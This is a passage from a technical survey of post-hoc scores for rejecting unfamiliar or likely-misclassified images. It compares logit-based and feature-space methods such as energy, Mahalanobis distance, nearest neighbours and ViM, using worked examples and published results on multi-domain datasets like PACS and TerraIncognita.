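The other argument is about probability density, or how common similar images are in the training distribution. Grathwohl and colleagues showed that Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), divided by an unknown constant, can be treated as a density over images. The constant is the same for every image, so ranking images by energy score would rank them by how typical they are. But ordinary training doesn't fit this density. The training loss depends only on the softmax probabilities, so adding any constant to all of an image's logits leaves the loss unchanged. Liu and colleagues answer that training still pushes up the energy score of training images by raising the logit of the correct class. That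 makes a high score on familiar images plausible, but it doesn't turn the score into a density.

Grathwohl and colleagues trained a network so that this quantity would behave as a density, but on CIFAR-10 against SVHN its density score reached an AUROC of only 67%, while the same network's softmax score reached 89%. Liu and colleagues' ordinary classifier, with no density training, reached 91% with energy. So energy is probably useful for some reason other than estimating density well. Li and colleagues add that even a perfect density would not be enough, because the chance that an image comes from another distribution also depends on how common such images are in that distribution.

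No other score can do better than softmax at rejecting wrong answers if the softmax score equals the true probability that the label is right. Heng and Soh (2025) prove this in *Know When to Abstain*, and prove the same for the margin when nearly all the probability also lies on two classes.

Softmax and margin are also safer when the level of the logits varies for reasons unrelated to correctness. Suppose that turning photographs into sketches lowered every logit by 3 and left the gaps between logits unchanged. The classifier would label the sketches the same way as the photographs, and a threshold on softmax or margin would accept just as many of them. A threshold on energy or max-logit could reject a large share, lowering coverage with no gain in accuracy, though this rejection is desirable under the new-domain target. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) describes a similar problem in software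 that ranks candidate diseases for a patient. A constant that differs from patient to patient can change the order of patients by top score, but it cancels out in the margin.

All four scores fail on some kinds of image. Li and colleagues point out that each score measures uncertainty about which known label fits an image, not about whether the image belongs to the training distribution. They tried to separate ImageNet photographs that show several classes, which are in-distribution but ambiguous, from images of unseen classes, and the AUROC was only about 60%. The opposite failure occurred with pictures of striped textures. The networks labelled these as confidently as ordinary photographs, so every score performed at about chance.

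Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested 20 detection methods across 396 classifiers and found that most methods poorly separated unfamiliar images from in-distribution images that the classifier had mislabelled. This is a defect when the target is new domains or new classes, but it hardly matters when the target is wrong answers, because the system should then reject both groups.

### Temperature and calibration

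*Temperature* is a positive number T that divides every logit before the softmax. A temperature above 1 shrinks the gaps between logits and makes the probabilities more even, and one below 1 does the opposite. The predicted label stays the same because dividing by a positive number doesn't change which logit is largest.

People usually adjust the temperature T to improve *calibration*. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it correctly labels 90% of the images with a softmax score of 0.9. Choosing T on validation images can bring confidence and accuracy closer together. However, calibration doesn't guarantee a useful ranking. A classifier that is right on 80% of images and gives every image a softmax score of 0.8 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't distinguish its mistakes from its correct labels. A classifier calibrated on photographs may also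 be poorly calibrated on sketches. If its accuracy drops from 90% to 60% while its softmax scores stay the same, it has become overconfident.

With two classes, temperature cannot change the order in which softmax ranks images, because the softmax score then depends only on the margin. With three or more it can. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) gives an example:

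| Logits | Softmax at T = 1 | Softmax at T = 3 | Margin at T = 1 | Margin at T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−2, −3, −3) | 0.576 | 0.411 | 1 | 0.33 |
| (0, −0.1, −3) | 0.512 | 0.428 | 0.1 | 0.03 |

The softmax score is higher for the first image at T = 1 and for the second at T = 3. Raising the temperature gives more weight to classes whose logits are far below the top one. The first image has two classes moderately close to the top, while the second has one very close and one far away. Moving from T = 1 to T = 3 divides both margins by 3. Because any temperature scales both margins equally, their order never changes, and the same is true of the max-logit scores.

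Researchers disagree about how much this matters. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* treats such swaps as rare, because two images tie only at isolated temperatures. But a change in temperature swaps every pair that ties somewhere between the old value and the new one. Liang, Peng and Sun multiplied the logits in their four-cluster example by 0.1, 1, 2 and 4 and got a different curve of error against coverage each time. As the factor grew, which is the same as lowering the temperature, the softmax curve approached the margin's, because at very low temperatures the softmax score depends only on the top class and its closest rival.

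Rescaling the logits can improve or worsen the softmax score's detection results without changing the classifier's accuracy. A fair comparison should therefore state the temperature, and any tuning should use in-distribution validation images. The energy score, T × log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T), also has a temperature, and changing it can change how images rank. Liu and colleagues tried values from 1 to 1,000, found that larger ones made detection worse, and recommend T = 1.

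### ReAct: clipping the features first

Logits are weighted sums of features, so a few extreme feature values can produce a large logit. Sun, Guo and Li (2021) found in *ReAct* that unfamiliar images often cause such extreme values. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, average values were fairly even across features for ordinary images, but some were very high for unfamiliar ones.

Their remedy has three steps:

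1. Collect feature values from in-distribution images and find a high percentile of them, usually the 90th. Call it c.
2. For a new image, replace every feature value above c with c.
3. Recompute the logits from the clipped features with the original last layer, and take the energy score.

Suppose the "elephant" logit is twice the sum of three features. A photographed elephant has features (0.9, 0.8, 0.7) and gets a logit of 4.8. A guitar has features (0.1, 0.2, 3.0) and gets a higher logit, 6.6. Clipping each feature at 1 leaves the elephant's logit at 4.8 and lowers the guitar's to 2.6.

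ReAct requires access to the features and the last layer's weights, and some in-distribution images to choose c. Clipping can change the predicted label, but a system can predict the label from the unclipped features and use the clipped ones only for the score.

On the ImageNet network, clipping at the 90th percentile lowered the false positive rate at the 95% threshold from 58.4% to 31.4%, averaged over four sets of images from unseen categories. The rate was 44.6% with clipping at the 99th percentile and 74.6% at the 65th, which is worse than with no clipping. Sun and colleagues chose the 90th percentile using random-noise images. This avoids tuning on the test sets but assumes that noise causes the same kind of spikes as real unfamiliar images, which they confirmed for this network. Clipping would not help detect a sketch whose features show no spikes.

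### LogitGap and the return to gaps

Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, proposed LogitGap, which averages the lead of the top logit over the next several:

LogitGap = [(z₁ − z₂) + (z₁ − z₃) + … + (z₁ − z_N)] / (N − 1)

They observed that familiar images tend to have a higher top logit and lower competing logits. They use only the top N classes because the lowest-ranked classes are unrelated to the image and mostly add noise. By default, N is 20% of the number of classes. One can also choose N using at most 100 in-distribution images and artificial unfamiliar ones made by blending features and adding noise.

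With N = 2, LogitGap is the margin. With a larger N, it can separate the two five-class images that have the same margin. For N = 5, (3, 2, −5, −5, −5) scores 6.25 and (3, 2, 2, 2, 2) scores 1. With N equal to the number of classes, LogitGap ranks images in the order that softmax approaches at very high temperatures. Liang, Hou and colleagues prove that LogitGap is at least as good as softmax once the temperature exceeds 2(K − 1). For ImageNet's 1,000 classes that threshold is 1,998, so the proof does not cover the usual temperature of 1.

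The LogitGap paper criticises softmax for ignoring the absolute size of the logits. Yet LogitGap also cancels any constant added to all of them, so it discards the shared level that the energy paper had argued for using five years earlier. Temperature doesn't change how LogitGap ranks images either. Unlike softmax, however, it preserves the size of large gaps between logits. Softmax scores of 0.9995 and 0.9999 are almost indistinguishable, while the gaps behind them may differ by a point or more.

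The experimental evidence for LogitGap is stronger than its proof. With CLIP classifying ImageNet, LogitGap's average AUROC over three sets of unseen classes was 79.2%, compared with 77.2% for softmax, 77.0% for max-logit and 74.8% for energy. The differences were smaller with a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, where LogitGap scored 90.6%, energy 90.0%, max-logit 89.9% and softmax 89.8%. ReAct scored 89.3%, slightly below energy without clipping.

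On that CIFAR-10 network, softmax has a lower FPR95 than energy (37.2% against 48.3%), the reverse of what Liu and colleagues found. The two results may not be comparable, because Liang, Hou and colleagues define FPR95 as Liu and colleagues do but follow the OpenOOD protocol, which swaps the positive and negative groups.

LogitGap brings only slight gains on new domains. Liang, Hou and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP with two methods, using one or four labelled photographs per ImageNet class, and treated all images from ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-Sketch as out-of-distribution. Adding LogitGap raised the average AUROC by 0.03 to 1.3 points. On ImageNet-R, which contains cartoons and other renditions, it lowered AUROC in three of the four cases.

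## Computing feature-space scores

A classifier's last layer discards most of the information in the features. A ResNet-50 describes each image with 2,048 features, and on PACS the last layer reduces them to seven logits. A feature-space score might therefore separate two images that have very different features but identical logits, which no score computed from the logits alone can do.

In the table, f is an image's feature vector and μ_c is the average feature vector of class c. Σ is a covariance matrix, which describes how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. The residual r is the part of f outside the directions in which training features vary most. A higher score still means a more familiar image, so distances have a minus sign.

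| Score | Formula | What to fit or store | Settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | −min over c of MD_c, where MD_c = (f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c) | class averages, one covariance matrix | none |
| Relative Mahalanobis | −min over c of (MD_c − MD₀) | the same, plus an overall average and covariance | none |
| Nearest neighbours | −(distance from f/‖f‖ to its k-th nearest stored vector) | one vector per training image | k, share of images stored |
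| ViM | log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) − α‖r‖ | main directions, the constant α | number of directions |
| Gaussian mixture | log Σₘ πₘ N(f; mₘ, Sₘ) | a weight, average and covariance per component | number and shape of components |
| PCA reconstruction | −‖r‖ | overall average, main directions | number of directions |

### Mahalanobis distance

The plain distance from an image to the nearest class average is hard to interpret. A distance of 2 means little in a direction where training features vary by 5, and a lot where they vary by 0.1. Mahalanobis distance corrects for this. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, applied it to trained classifiers:

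1. Run the training images through the network and average the feature vectors of each class.
2. Subtract from each training vector its own class average, and compute one covariance matrix from all the differences.
3. For a new image, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance MD_c to every class average.
4. Take the smallest of these distances and reverse its sign.

The shared matrix in step 2 is an average of the class covariances weighted by class size, as *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains. It is easy to use the covariance of the whole dataset by mistake, which would also include the differences between the class means.

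An invented example with two features shows what the distance adds. The mean feature vector is (3, 0) for elephants and (−3, 0) for horses. Within each class, the first feature has variance 1, the second has variance 0.25, and the two are uncorrelated. The classifier uses only the first feature, x, and outputs a logit of 3x for "elephant" and −3x for "horse".

An image with features (3, 2) gets logits of 9 and −9, the same as an image at (3, 0), so the two images also have the same softmax, margin, max-logit and energy scores. With uncorrelated features, the squared Mahalanobis distance is the sum of the squared differences, each divided by its variance. From (3, 2) to the elephant average it is 0²/1 + 2²/0.25 = 16, and to the horse average it is 52. The score is the negative of the smaller distance, so (3, 2) scores −16 and (3, 0) scores 0. If each class follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped)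 distribution, 95% of in-distribution images score above about −6, so the threshold rejects (3, 2).

Lee and colleagues justify the Gaussian assumption by its connection to softmax. If the features of each class are Gaussian and all classes share one covariance matrix, the correct class probabilities are a softmax over weighted sums of the features. Trained classifiers have this form, so their features may be Gaussian, although features with many other distributions can also feed a softmax layer. Their better evidence is that assigning each image to the nearest class average, by Mahalanobis distance, was about as accurate as the original classifier on three datasets. This supports the positions of the averages but gives little evidence about regions far from all of them, where detection matters most.

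Papers use different versions of the method of Lee and colleagues. The full version also alters each image's pixels slightly to raise its score, and combines scores from several layers. With CIFAR-10 as the training data, these additions raised the share of SVHN house numbers rejected at the 95% threshold from 54.5% to 96.4%. But they can also make detection worse. In *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022), adding lower layers on an ImageNet network reduced average AUROC from 87% to 56%. Most later work uses only the last features, and so do the formulas here.

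This version has no settings to tune. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, it stores 1,000 averages and a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix, about 25 megabytes in total. Scoring an image takes a few million multiplications, compared with the billions the network itself performs.

### The relative variant

Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, observed that Mahalanobis distance often fails when the new classes resemble the training classes. They trained a network on CIFAR-100, tested it on CIFAR-10 images, and split the distance into contributions from separate directions in feature space. The CIFAR-10 images were clearly further away than CIFAR-100 images in the 120 directions where training features varied most. Both sets were about equally far away in the remaining directions, but there were so many of these that their total contribution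 masked this difference.

Their fix fits one more Gaussian to all the training features, ignoring the class labels, and subtracts its distance, MD₀, from every class distance. In directions where the classes don't differ, the two distances nearly cancel. AUROC on the CIFAR task rose from 75% to 81%. The advantage mostly disappeared when they fine-tuned large pretrained networks on the training classes, and they suggest fine-tuning had already removed those uninformative directions.

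In the elephant example, the overall average is (0, 0), and the overall variances are 10 and 0.25, because the gap between the classes adds 9 to the first variance. For (3, 2), MD₀ is 9/10 + 4/0.25 = 16.9, so the relative score is −(16 − 16.9) = 0.9. For (3, 0), the relative score is −(0 − 0.9), also 0.9. The subtraction cancels the second feature's contribution, so the relative score, like the logits, cannot detect this shift.

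The variant needs a second covariance matrix, which roughly doubles the storage, and it still has no settings.

### Nearest neighbours

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, drop the Gaussian assumption and compare each image with the training images directly:

1. Divide each training feature vector by its length, so that all have length 1, and store them.
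2. Divide the new image's feature vector by its length in the same way.
3. Find the stored vectors closest to it. As Humblot-Renaux and colleagues note, the search ignores their classes.
4. Take the distance to the k-th closest and reverse its sign.

Normalising the feature vectors is essential. On one ImageNet network, skipping this step raised the share of unfamiliar images accepted at the 95% threshold by 61 percentage points. Familiar images tended to have longer feature vectors in that network, so these vectors could be far apart even when they pointed in similar directions. After normalisation, the distance between vectors depends only on the angle between them.

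The number k sets which nearest neighbour the distance is measured to. With k = 1, a single odd training image can make an unfamiliar image look familiar. A large k reduces this risk, but the kth neighbour may then belong to a different class from the image being scored. Sun and colleagues tried values from 1 to 5,000 and chose 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet. ImageNet has roughly 1,200 training images per class, so k = 1,000 covers most of a class. In a camera-trap dataset, a rare animal might have only 40 training images. With k = 50, the 50th neighbour would have to be another species, so ordinary pictures of that animal would tend to get low scores.

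Storage grows with the training set. Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026), in *CORE*, put it at about 10 gigabytes for ImageNet, while all of PACS needs about 80 megabytes. Scoring took 10.3 milliseconds per image in Sun and colleagues' ImageNet test, compared with 7.0 for softmax and 35.8 for their implementation of Mahalanobis. Storing a random 1% of the training images cut the 10.3 milliseconds to 7.0. Detection stayed almost the same as long as k was reduced in proportion, from 1,000 to 10.

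On that network, nearest neighbours accepted 54.7% of unfamiliar images at the 95% threshold, compared with 58.4% for energy and 87.4% for Mahalanobis. Nearest neighbours beat energy only on close-up pictures of textures, accepting 10.9% of them compared with 53.7% for energy. Energy did better on the other three test sets, which contain plants and scenes.

In the elephant example, normalising moves (3, 2) to about (0.83, 0.55) and (3, 0) to (1, 0). If the system stores 1,000 Gaussian training vectors per class and uses k = 10, the tenth-nearest neighbour is about 0.11 away from the first point and 0.002 from the second. For 95% of in-distribution images, this distance is at most about 0.03, so the nearest-neighbour method also rejects (3, 2).

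### ViM

ViM (virtual-logit matching) combines features with logits, although papers often list it with the feature-space scores, as Müller and colleagues do. A good result for ViM is therefore not evidence that features alone work well.

Wang and colleagues compute it in five steps:

1. Move the origin of feature space so that the last layer needs no constant terms. The logits are then plain weighted sums of the shifted features.
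2. Find the directions in which the shifted training features are largest on average, and keep the top D. (Mathematically, these are the eigenvectors of XᵀX with the largest eigenvalues, where the rows of X are the shifted training vectors.) They span the *principal subspace*.
3. For a new image, remove the part of its feature vector that lies in this subspace. The leftover r is what remains, and ‖r‖ is its length.
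4. Multiply ‖r‖ by a constant α to get a *virtual logit*, as if the classifier had an extra class for unfamiliar images. The constant is the average largest logit divided by the average leftover length, both over training images, so the virtual logit is about as large as a typical top logit.
5. Add the virtual logit to the real ones and apply softmax. The probability of the virtual class is high when the image looks unfamiliar.

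With the sign reversed, this probability ranks images in exactly the same order as

ViM score = log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) − α‖r‖

which is the energy score minus the virtual logit. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier describe the two parts as class-dependent logits and a class-agnostic leftover.

ViM's two parts, the leftover and energy, help on different images. With BiT, an ImageNet network, the leftover alone had an AUROC of 97.7% on textures, compared with 81.1% for energy. On plants from the iNaturalist collection, energy had 84.5%, compared with 76.8% for the leftover. ViM beat both parts on both sets, with 98.9% on textures and 89.3% on plants. Its gain over energy was smaller on the plants, which had the smallest leftovers of the four sets tested.

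Wang and colleagues keep 1,000 directions when there are more than 1,500 features and 512 otherwise, and report that detection changes little over a wide range of these numbers. They estimate the directions from 200,000 training images. Changing α can improve results on one test set, but rarely on all of them. Scoring takes about as much computation as the last layer.

For the elephants, the first feature is the only direction needed, so the leftover is the size of the second feature. The average top logit is 9 and the average leftover is about 0.4, so α is about 22.6. At (3, 2), the leftover is 2 and the virtual logit is about 45, which gives a ViM score of 9 − 45 = −36. At (3, 0), the leftover is zero and the score is 9.

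### Gaussian mixtures and PCA reconstruction

A *Gaussian mixture* describes the training features as a weighted sum of Gaussian clusters. The score is the logarithm of the mixture's density at the image's features. An iterative procedure usually fits the weights, averages and covariances together, but the number of clusters must be chosen beforehand. A mixture can follow more complicated shapes than one Gaussian per class, but it has far more parameters to estimate. Ten clusters with full covariance matrices over 2,048 features require about 21 million separate variances and covariances. Müller and Hein (2025) note in *Mahalanobis++* that mixtures have worked on small datasets with changes to training, but that nobody has made them work as post-hoc scores on ImageNet.

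Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the training features vary most. The *reconstruction* score projects an image's features onto the top few directions, maps them back to the full space, and measures how far the result is from the original features. This is essentially ViM's leftover without the logits, except that PCA measures from the average training feature. The score needs only the average and the chosen directions, and scoring an image takes little compute. But it ignores where an image lands within those directions. In the example, an image at (300, 0) would have no reconstruction error, even though no elephant is near it.

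*Frustratingly Easy Feature Reconstruction for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a related method that takes the main directions from the last layer's weights. It needs no training images, which helps when the training data are private. The method normalises the image's feature vector and scores the image by how much of the vector's length lies in those directions. The score is 1 for features (3, 0) and 0.83 for (3, 2).

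### Directions the classifier ignores

The second feature in the example is a direction that doesn't affect the logits, and real classifiers have many of these. With 2,048 features and seven logits, there are at least 2,041 independent ones. A classifier with more classes than features may have none. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers changed images drastically while moving their features almost only in such directions. The changed images looked like nothing in the training data, but the classifier's confidence stayed high.

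Yang and colleagues found useful information in a similar part of the feature vector, which they isolated by removing the component aligned with the predicted class's weights. The remainder can still affect the other logits, so the classifier may still use it. It tended to point in a common direction for familiar images of the same class, but less so for unfamiliar images. A score based only on this direction had an average AUROC of 81.3% across five combinations of network and training data, compared with 80.6% for energy. Combining the two scores gave 84.9%.

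All this favours the feature-space scores if the image at (3, 2) is a guitar, but it could equally be a sketched elephant. Suppose sketching an animal adds 2 to its second feature and leaves the first unchanged. The classifier then labels about 99.9% of the sketches correctly, the same share as for the photographs. The last column of the table gives each score's coverage of these sketches at its 95% threshold. The table also includes an ambiguous image at (0.2, 0), almost on the boundary between the classes.

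| Score | (3, 0) | (3, 2) | (0.2, 0) | 95% threshold | Coverage of sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.9997 | 95% |
| Mahalanobis | 0 | −16 | −7.8 | −6.0 | 4% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.9 | 0.9 | −7.8 | −2.8 | 95% |
| Nearest neighbours (k = 10) | −0.002 | −0.11 | −0.002 | −0.03 | 14% |
| ViM | 9 | −36 | 0.9 | −14 | 3% |

Mahalanobis, nearest neighbours and ViM reject most of the sketches, with no gain in accuracy. This is a success under the new-domain target but a serious failure under the other two, because the classifier would have labelled nearly all of the sketches correctly. Softmax and relative Mahalanobis keep the sketches, but they would also accept a guitar at (3, 2). If the sketched elephant and the guitar have the same features, no score or threshold can accept the elephant and reject the guitar.

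Neither feature-space score flags the ambiguous image. Its nearest-neighbour distance is zero, because normalising turns both (0.2, 0) and (3, 0) into (1, 0). Its ViM score is also low, because the image has no leftover and the fall in energy is small compared with the leftover penalty. Under the wrong-answer target, using either score would mean keeping the image most likely to be mislabelled and rejecting the sketch that the classifier labels correctly.

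The example is exaggerated because it has only two features. A real drawing style probably moves features partly in directions that don't affect the logits and partly in directions that do. ViM also misses some of the movement that doesn't affect the logits. On PACS, a principal subspace of 1,000 directions must contain at least 993 that no logit depends on, and a shift within those adds nothing to the residual that ViM measures. Mahalanobis and nearest neighbours can still detect such a shift.

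### Why Mahalanobis, mixtures and PCA can fail where neighbours succeed

One possible reason is a poor covariance estimate. A covariance matrix for 2,048 features has about 2.1 million separate entries, while PACS has fewer than five images per feature even before one domain is held out. Mahalanobis distance uses the inverse of this matrix, so it magnifies errors in the directions with the smallest variances. If a small sample gave the second feature a variance of 0.1 instead of 0.25, the squared distance of (3, 2) would rise from 16 to 40. Mixtures divide the same images among several covariance matrices, which should make the problem worse.

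The arithmetic in that argument is correct, but there is evidence that it isn't the main explanation. When Yang and colleagues cut the ImageNet training images available to the scores from the full set to about 13 per class, the AUROC of Mahalanobis with normalised features fell by only 1.4 points on a ResNet-50, while that of nearest neighbours fell by 6.5. Leaving k unchanged could cause the larger drop, since with 13 images per class the 50th neighbour has to come from another class. Yang and colleagues also blame hubness, the tendency in high-dimensional spaces for a few stored points to become neighbours of very many others, which makes unfamiliar images seem close to the training data.

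A second reason, for which there is direct evidence, is that the clusters are not Gaussian. A standard statistical test that Sun and colleagues ran on their features rejected the Gaussian assumption for every class. With many images, such a test rejects the assumption even when the deviations are harmless, so the result alone doesn't show that they hurt detection. Müller and Hein come closer to showing that they do. In networks where Mahalanobis worked badly, the lengths of the feature vectors varied far more than a Gaussian allows, and the spread differed between classes. Images with short feature vectors scored as familiar even when they were out-of-distribution.

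This explains why Bitterwolf and colleagues found that Mahalanobis could miss synthetic images that should be easy to detect, such as a single plain colour. These images barely activate the network, so their feature vectors are short. On one network, Mahalanobis failed 10 of 17 tests on synthetic images. It failed none when Müller and Hein divided every feature vector by its length before fitting the averages and covariance.

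Normalising the features also makes the advantage of nearest neighbours over Mahalanobis less certain. Sun and colleagues compared nearest neighbours on normalised features with Mahalanobis on unnormalised ones, so part of the difference may have come from normalising. Across 44 ImageNet networks, normalising lowered Mahalanobis's average false positive rate on new classes from 42.5% to 34.9%, while nearest neighbours averaged 48.9%. One of these networks was a ResNet-50 trained to pull images of the same class together, the kind of training with which nearest neighbours had done best. On that network, normalising lowered Mahalanobis's rate from 95.5% to 44.5%, just below the 47.0% for nearest neighbours. This result may not hold for other networks, but comparisons of the two scores should use normalised features for both.

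The third reason matters most for multi-domain datasets, though it is supported mainly by reasoning. A class trained on several domains may form several clusters. Suppose photographed elephants centre on (3, 2) and cartoon elephants on (3, −2), with equal numbers of each, and horses split the same way between (−3, 2) and (−3, −2). The elephant average is then (3, 0), where there are almost no elephants. The shared variance of the second feature rises from 0.25 to 4.25 because it includes the gap between the domains.

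An image in the gap at (3, 0) gets the best possible Mahalanobis score, while a typical photograph at (3, 2) scores −0.94. PCA with one direction also ranks them in the wrong order, since the typical photograph has a residual of 2 and the image in the gap has none. Nearest-neighbour scoring ranks them correctly. With 1,000 stored elephants, the tenth-nearest neighbour is about 0.23 away from the image in the gap and 0.005 from the typical photograph. A mixture with one component per domain would also rank them correctly if the fitting procedure found those clusters.

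The closest published evidence concerns backgrounds rather than drawing styles. In *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2025) studied datasets in which most images of a class share a background. A single average per class was too close to the features of the common background, so unfamiliar objects against that background were scored as familiar. They split each class into groups, using the training images that the class averages misclassified, and scored images by distance to the nearest group average. The method's AUROC was on average 4.7 points higher than that of the next best method. Their distance didn't use a covariance matrix, so the result supports using several centres per class but doesn't test the inflated variance.

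Inflated variance may even help if the classifier is meant to keep answering on new domains. In the two-cluster example, a new style that moved elephants to (3, 4) would have a squared Mahalanobis distance of 16/4.25, or about 3.8, which is below the 95% threshold. With photographs alone as training data, the same move of 2 gave a squared distance of 16. Training on several styles can make the Mahalanobis score more tolerant of further changes in the same direction, so it would detect new domains less well but reject fewer images that the classifier labels correctly.

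## Results on six multi-domain datasets

Müller and colleagues (2023) appear to have published the fullest comparison of these scores on held-out domains. They tested whether a classifier is more accurate on the new-domain images that a score accepts, and how many images the system must reject to reach that accuracy. The comparison therefore mainly tests the wrong-answer target, and a score gets no credit for rejecting sketches that the classifier would have labelled correctly.

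### What they ran

The nine scores were softmax, max-logit, energy, energy after ReAct clipping, Mahalanobis distance, nearest neighbours (k = 1), ViM, a Gaussian mixture and PCA reconstruction. The comparison did not include the logit margin or relative Mahalanobis, and LogitGap did not exist yet.

Müller and colleagues applied all nine scores to nine classifiers. Three of these, a ResNet and two transformers (Vision Transformer and Swin), had ordinary training. The other six were trained with methods designed to cope with new domains (Fish, Group DRO, SD, SagNet, Mixup and VREx). Group DRO, for example, gives extra weight to the training domains where the classifier does worst, and Mixup trains on blends of two images. With 32 held-out domains, there were 2,592 experiments (32 domains × 9 classifiers × 9 scores).

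Each experiment produced three numbers at the 95% threshold: coverage of shifted images, OOD-gain and ID-gain. OOD-gain is the accuracy on accepted shifted images minus the accuracy on all shifted images, and ID-gain is the accuracy on accepted shifted images minus the accuracy on ordinary images. Suppose a classifier is right on 95% of ordinary images and 84% of cartoons, and a score accepts cartoons on which it is right 93% of the time. OOD-gain is then 9 points and ID-gain is −2. OOD-gain minus ID-gain is 11 points, the accuracy the classifier lost by moving to cartoons. This difference doesn't depend on the score, so it is a useful measure of how hard a domain is.

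One of their illustrations uses the ordinary ResNet on PACS cartoons, with nearest neighbours as the score. The classifier correctly labelled nine out of nine cartoons with the most familiar scores and two out of nine with the least familiar scores. Accuracy on the accepted images should keep rising like this as the threshold gets stricter. The scores typically showed this pattern, but to very different degrees.

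### The main results

The table gives the median OOD-gain in percentage points, followed by the median coverage of shifted images.

| Score | PACS | OfficeHome | VLCS | TerraIncognita | DomainNet | SVIRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 7 / 84% | 8 / 84% | 2 / 93% | 4 / 85% | 3 / 94% | 4 / 60% |
| Max-logit | 9 / 80% | 9 / 81% | 2 / 92% | 5 / 85% | 2 / 93% | 2 / 67% |
| Energy | 9 / 79% | 8 / 82% | 2 / 93% | 5 / 85% | 2 / 94% | 2 / 67% |
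| Mahalanobis | 1 / 80% | 1 / 91% | 0 / 93% | 5 / 62% | −1 / 92% | 2 / 20% |
| Nearest neighbours | 11 / 66% | 8 / 82% | 2 / 87% | 32 / 37% | 4 / 85% | 4 / 28% |
| ViM | 9 / 66% | 5 / 87% | 2 / 85% | 28 / 41% | 2 / 90% | 4 / 19% |

The median ID-gains, also in points, show how close the accepted images came to ordinary accuracy.

| Score | PACS | OfficeHome | VLCS | TerraIncognita | DomainNet | SVIRO |
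|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | −4 | −12 | −10 | −38 | −8 | 0 |
| Max-logit | −3 | −13 | −10 | −34 | −8 | 0 |
| Energy | −3 | −14 | −10 | −33 | −9 | 0 |
| Mahalanobis | −8 | −17 | −11 | −33 | −11 | 0 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0 | −13 | −9 | −8 | −6 | 0 |
| ViM | 0 | −14 | −8 | −13 | −8 | 0 |

Each entry is the median over all held-out domains and classifiers for that dataset, with 36 classifiers for PACS and 90 for SVIRO. Results vary widely around these medians. On PACS, the 90% interval for OOD-gain runs from 1 to 18 points for nearest neighbours and from 1 to 14 for softmax. Müller and colleagues call these confidence intervals, but they are so wide that they probably describe the spread across domains and classifiers, not the uncertainty of the median.

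Overlapping intervals don't prove that two scores are equally good, because both scores were computed on the same classifiers and images. The PACS intervals would overlap even if nearest neighbours beat softmax by a few points in almost every experiment. Medians can't show whether this happened, but a table of paired differences would. The difference is clearer on TerraIncognita, where the interval is 12 to 51 for nearest neighbours and 1 to 12 for softmax.

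Subtracting medians is also less exact than subtracting results from a single experiment. For a given classifier and domain, OOD-gain minus ID-gain should be the same for every score. With the medians for TerraIncognita, the difference ranges from 35 to 42 points depending on the score, so arithmetic on these tables is accurate only to within several points.

Max-logit and energy give almost identical results on all six datasets, as expected, since the two scores differ only for ambiguous images. ReAct clipping left the energy score's median OOD-gain and ID-gain unchanged on every dataset, although it had helped greatly with unseen classes on ImageNet. Perhaps new drawing styles and new camera sites don't produce the extreme feature values that clipping removes, but nobody seems to have checked this on these networks.

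### Why PACS and TerraIncognita look so different

Feature-space scores do best overall, and most of their advantage comes from two datasets. On PACS, nearest neighbours gained 11 points at 66% coverage, while softmax gained 7 at 84%. On TerraIncognita, nearest neighbours gained 32 points at 37% coverage, while softmax gained 4 at 85%.

On the other datasets, there is little reason to prefer nearest neighbours to softmax. The two methods had the same median gain on OfficeHome, VLCS and SVIRO, but softmax accepted more images on all three. On DomainNet, nearest neighbours gained one more point than softmax but accepted 9% fewer of the images.

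One difference between PACS and TerraIncognita is that there were fewer mistakes to catch on PACS. The classifiers' accuracy fell by about 11 points on the new domain in PACS and about 40 in TerraIncognita. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's ResNet-50 correctly classified 85.7% of images from new domains in PACS and 47.2% in TerraIncognita, leaving room for gains of at most 14.3 and 52.8 points, respectively.

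This explains why nearest neighbours could gain more on TerraIncognita, but not why softmax gained less. Nearest neighbours achieved roughly three quarters of the possible gain on PACS and three fifths on TerraIncognita, while softmax's share fell from about half to less than a tenth. The classifiers evidently stayed confident at new camera sites, since 85% of the images scored above a softmax threshold that 95% of ordinary images exceed, even though about half of the predicted labels were wrong.

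The background is a likely reason. A camera trap photographs the same scene for months, so a network can learn to use that scene to help identify the animal. At a new site, the unfamiliar vegetation would move the features away from those of every stored image and raise the nearest-neighbour distance, while the logits could still strongly favour one species. Müller and colleagues did not test this explanation.

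Combining their medians with those accuracies gives a rough idea of how each score would treat 1,000 shifted images. The accuracies come from someone else's networks, so only the large differences are meaningful.

| | Right labels available | Kept by nearest neighbours | Kept by softmax | Wrong labels available | Accepted by nearest neighbours | Accepted by softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
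| PACS | 857 | 638 | 779 | 143 | 22 | 61 |
| TerraIncognita | 472 | 293 | 435 | 528 | 77 | 415 |

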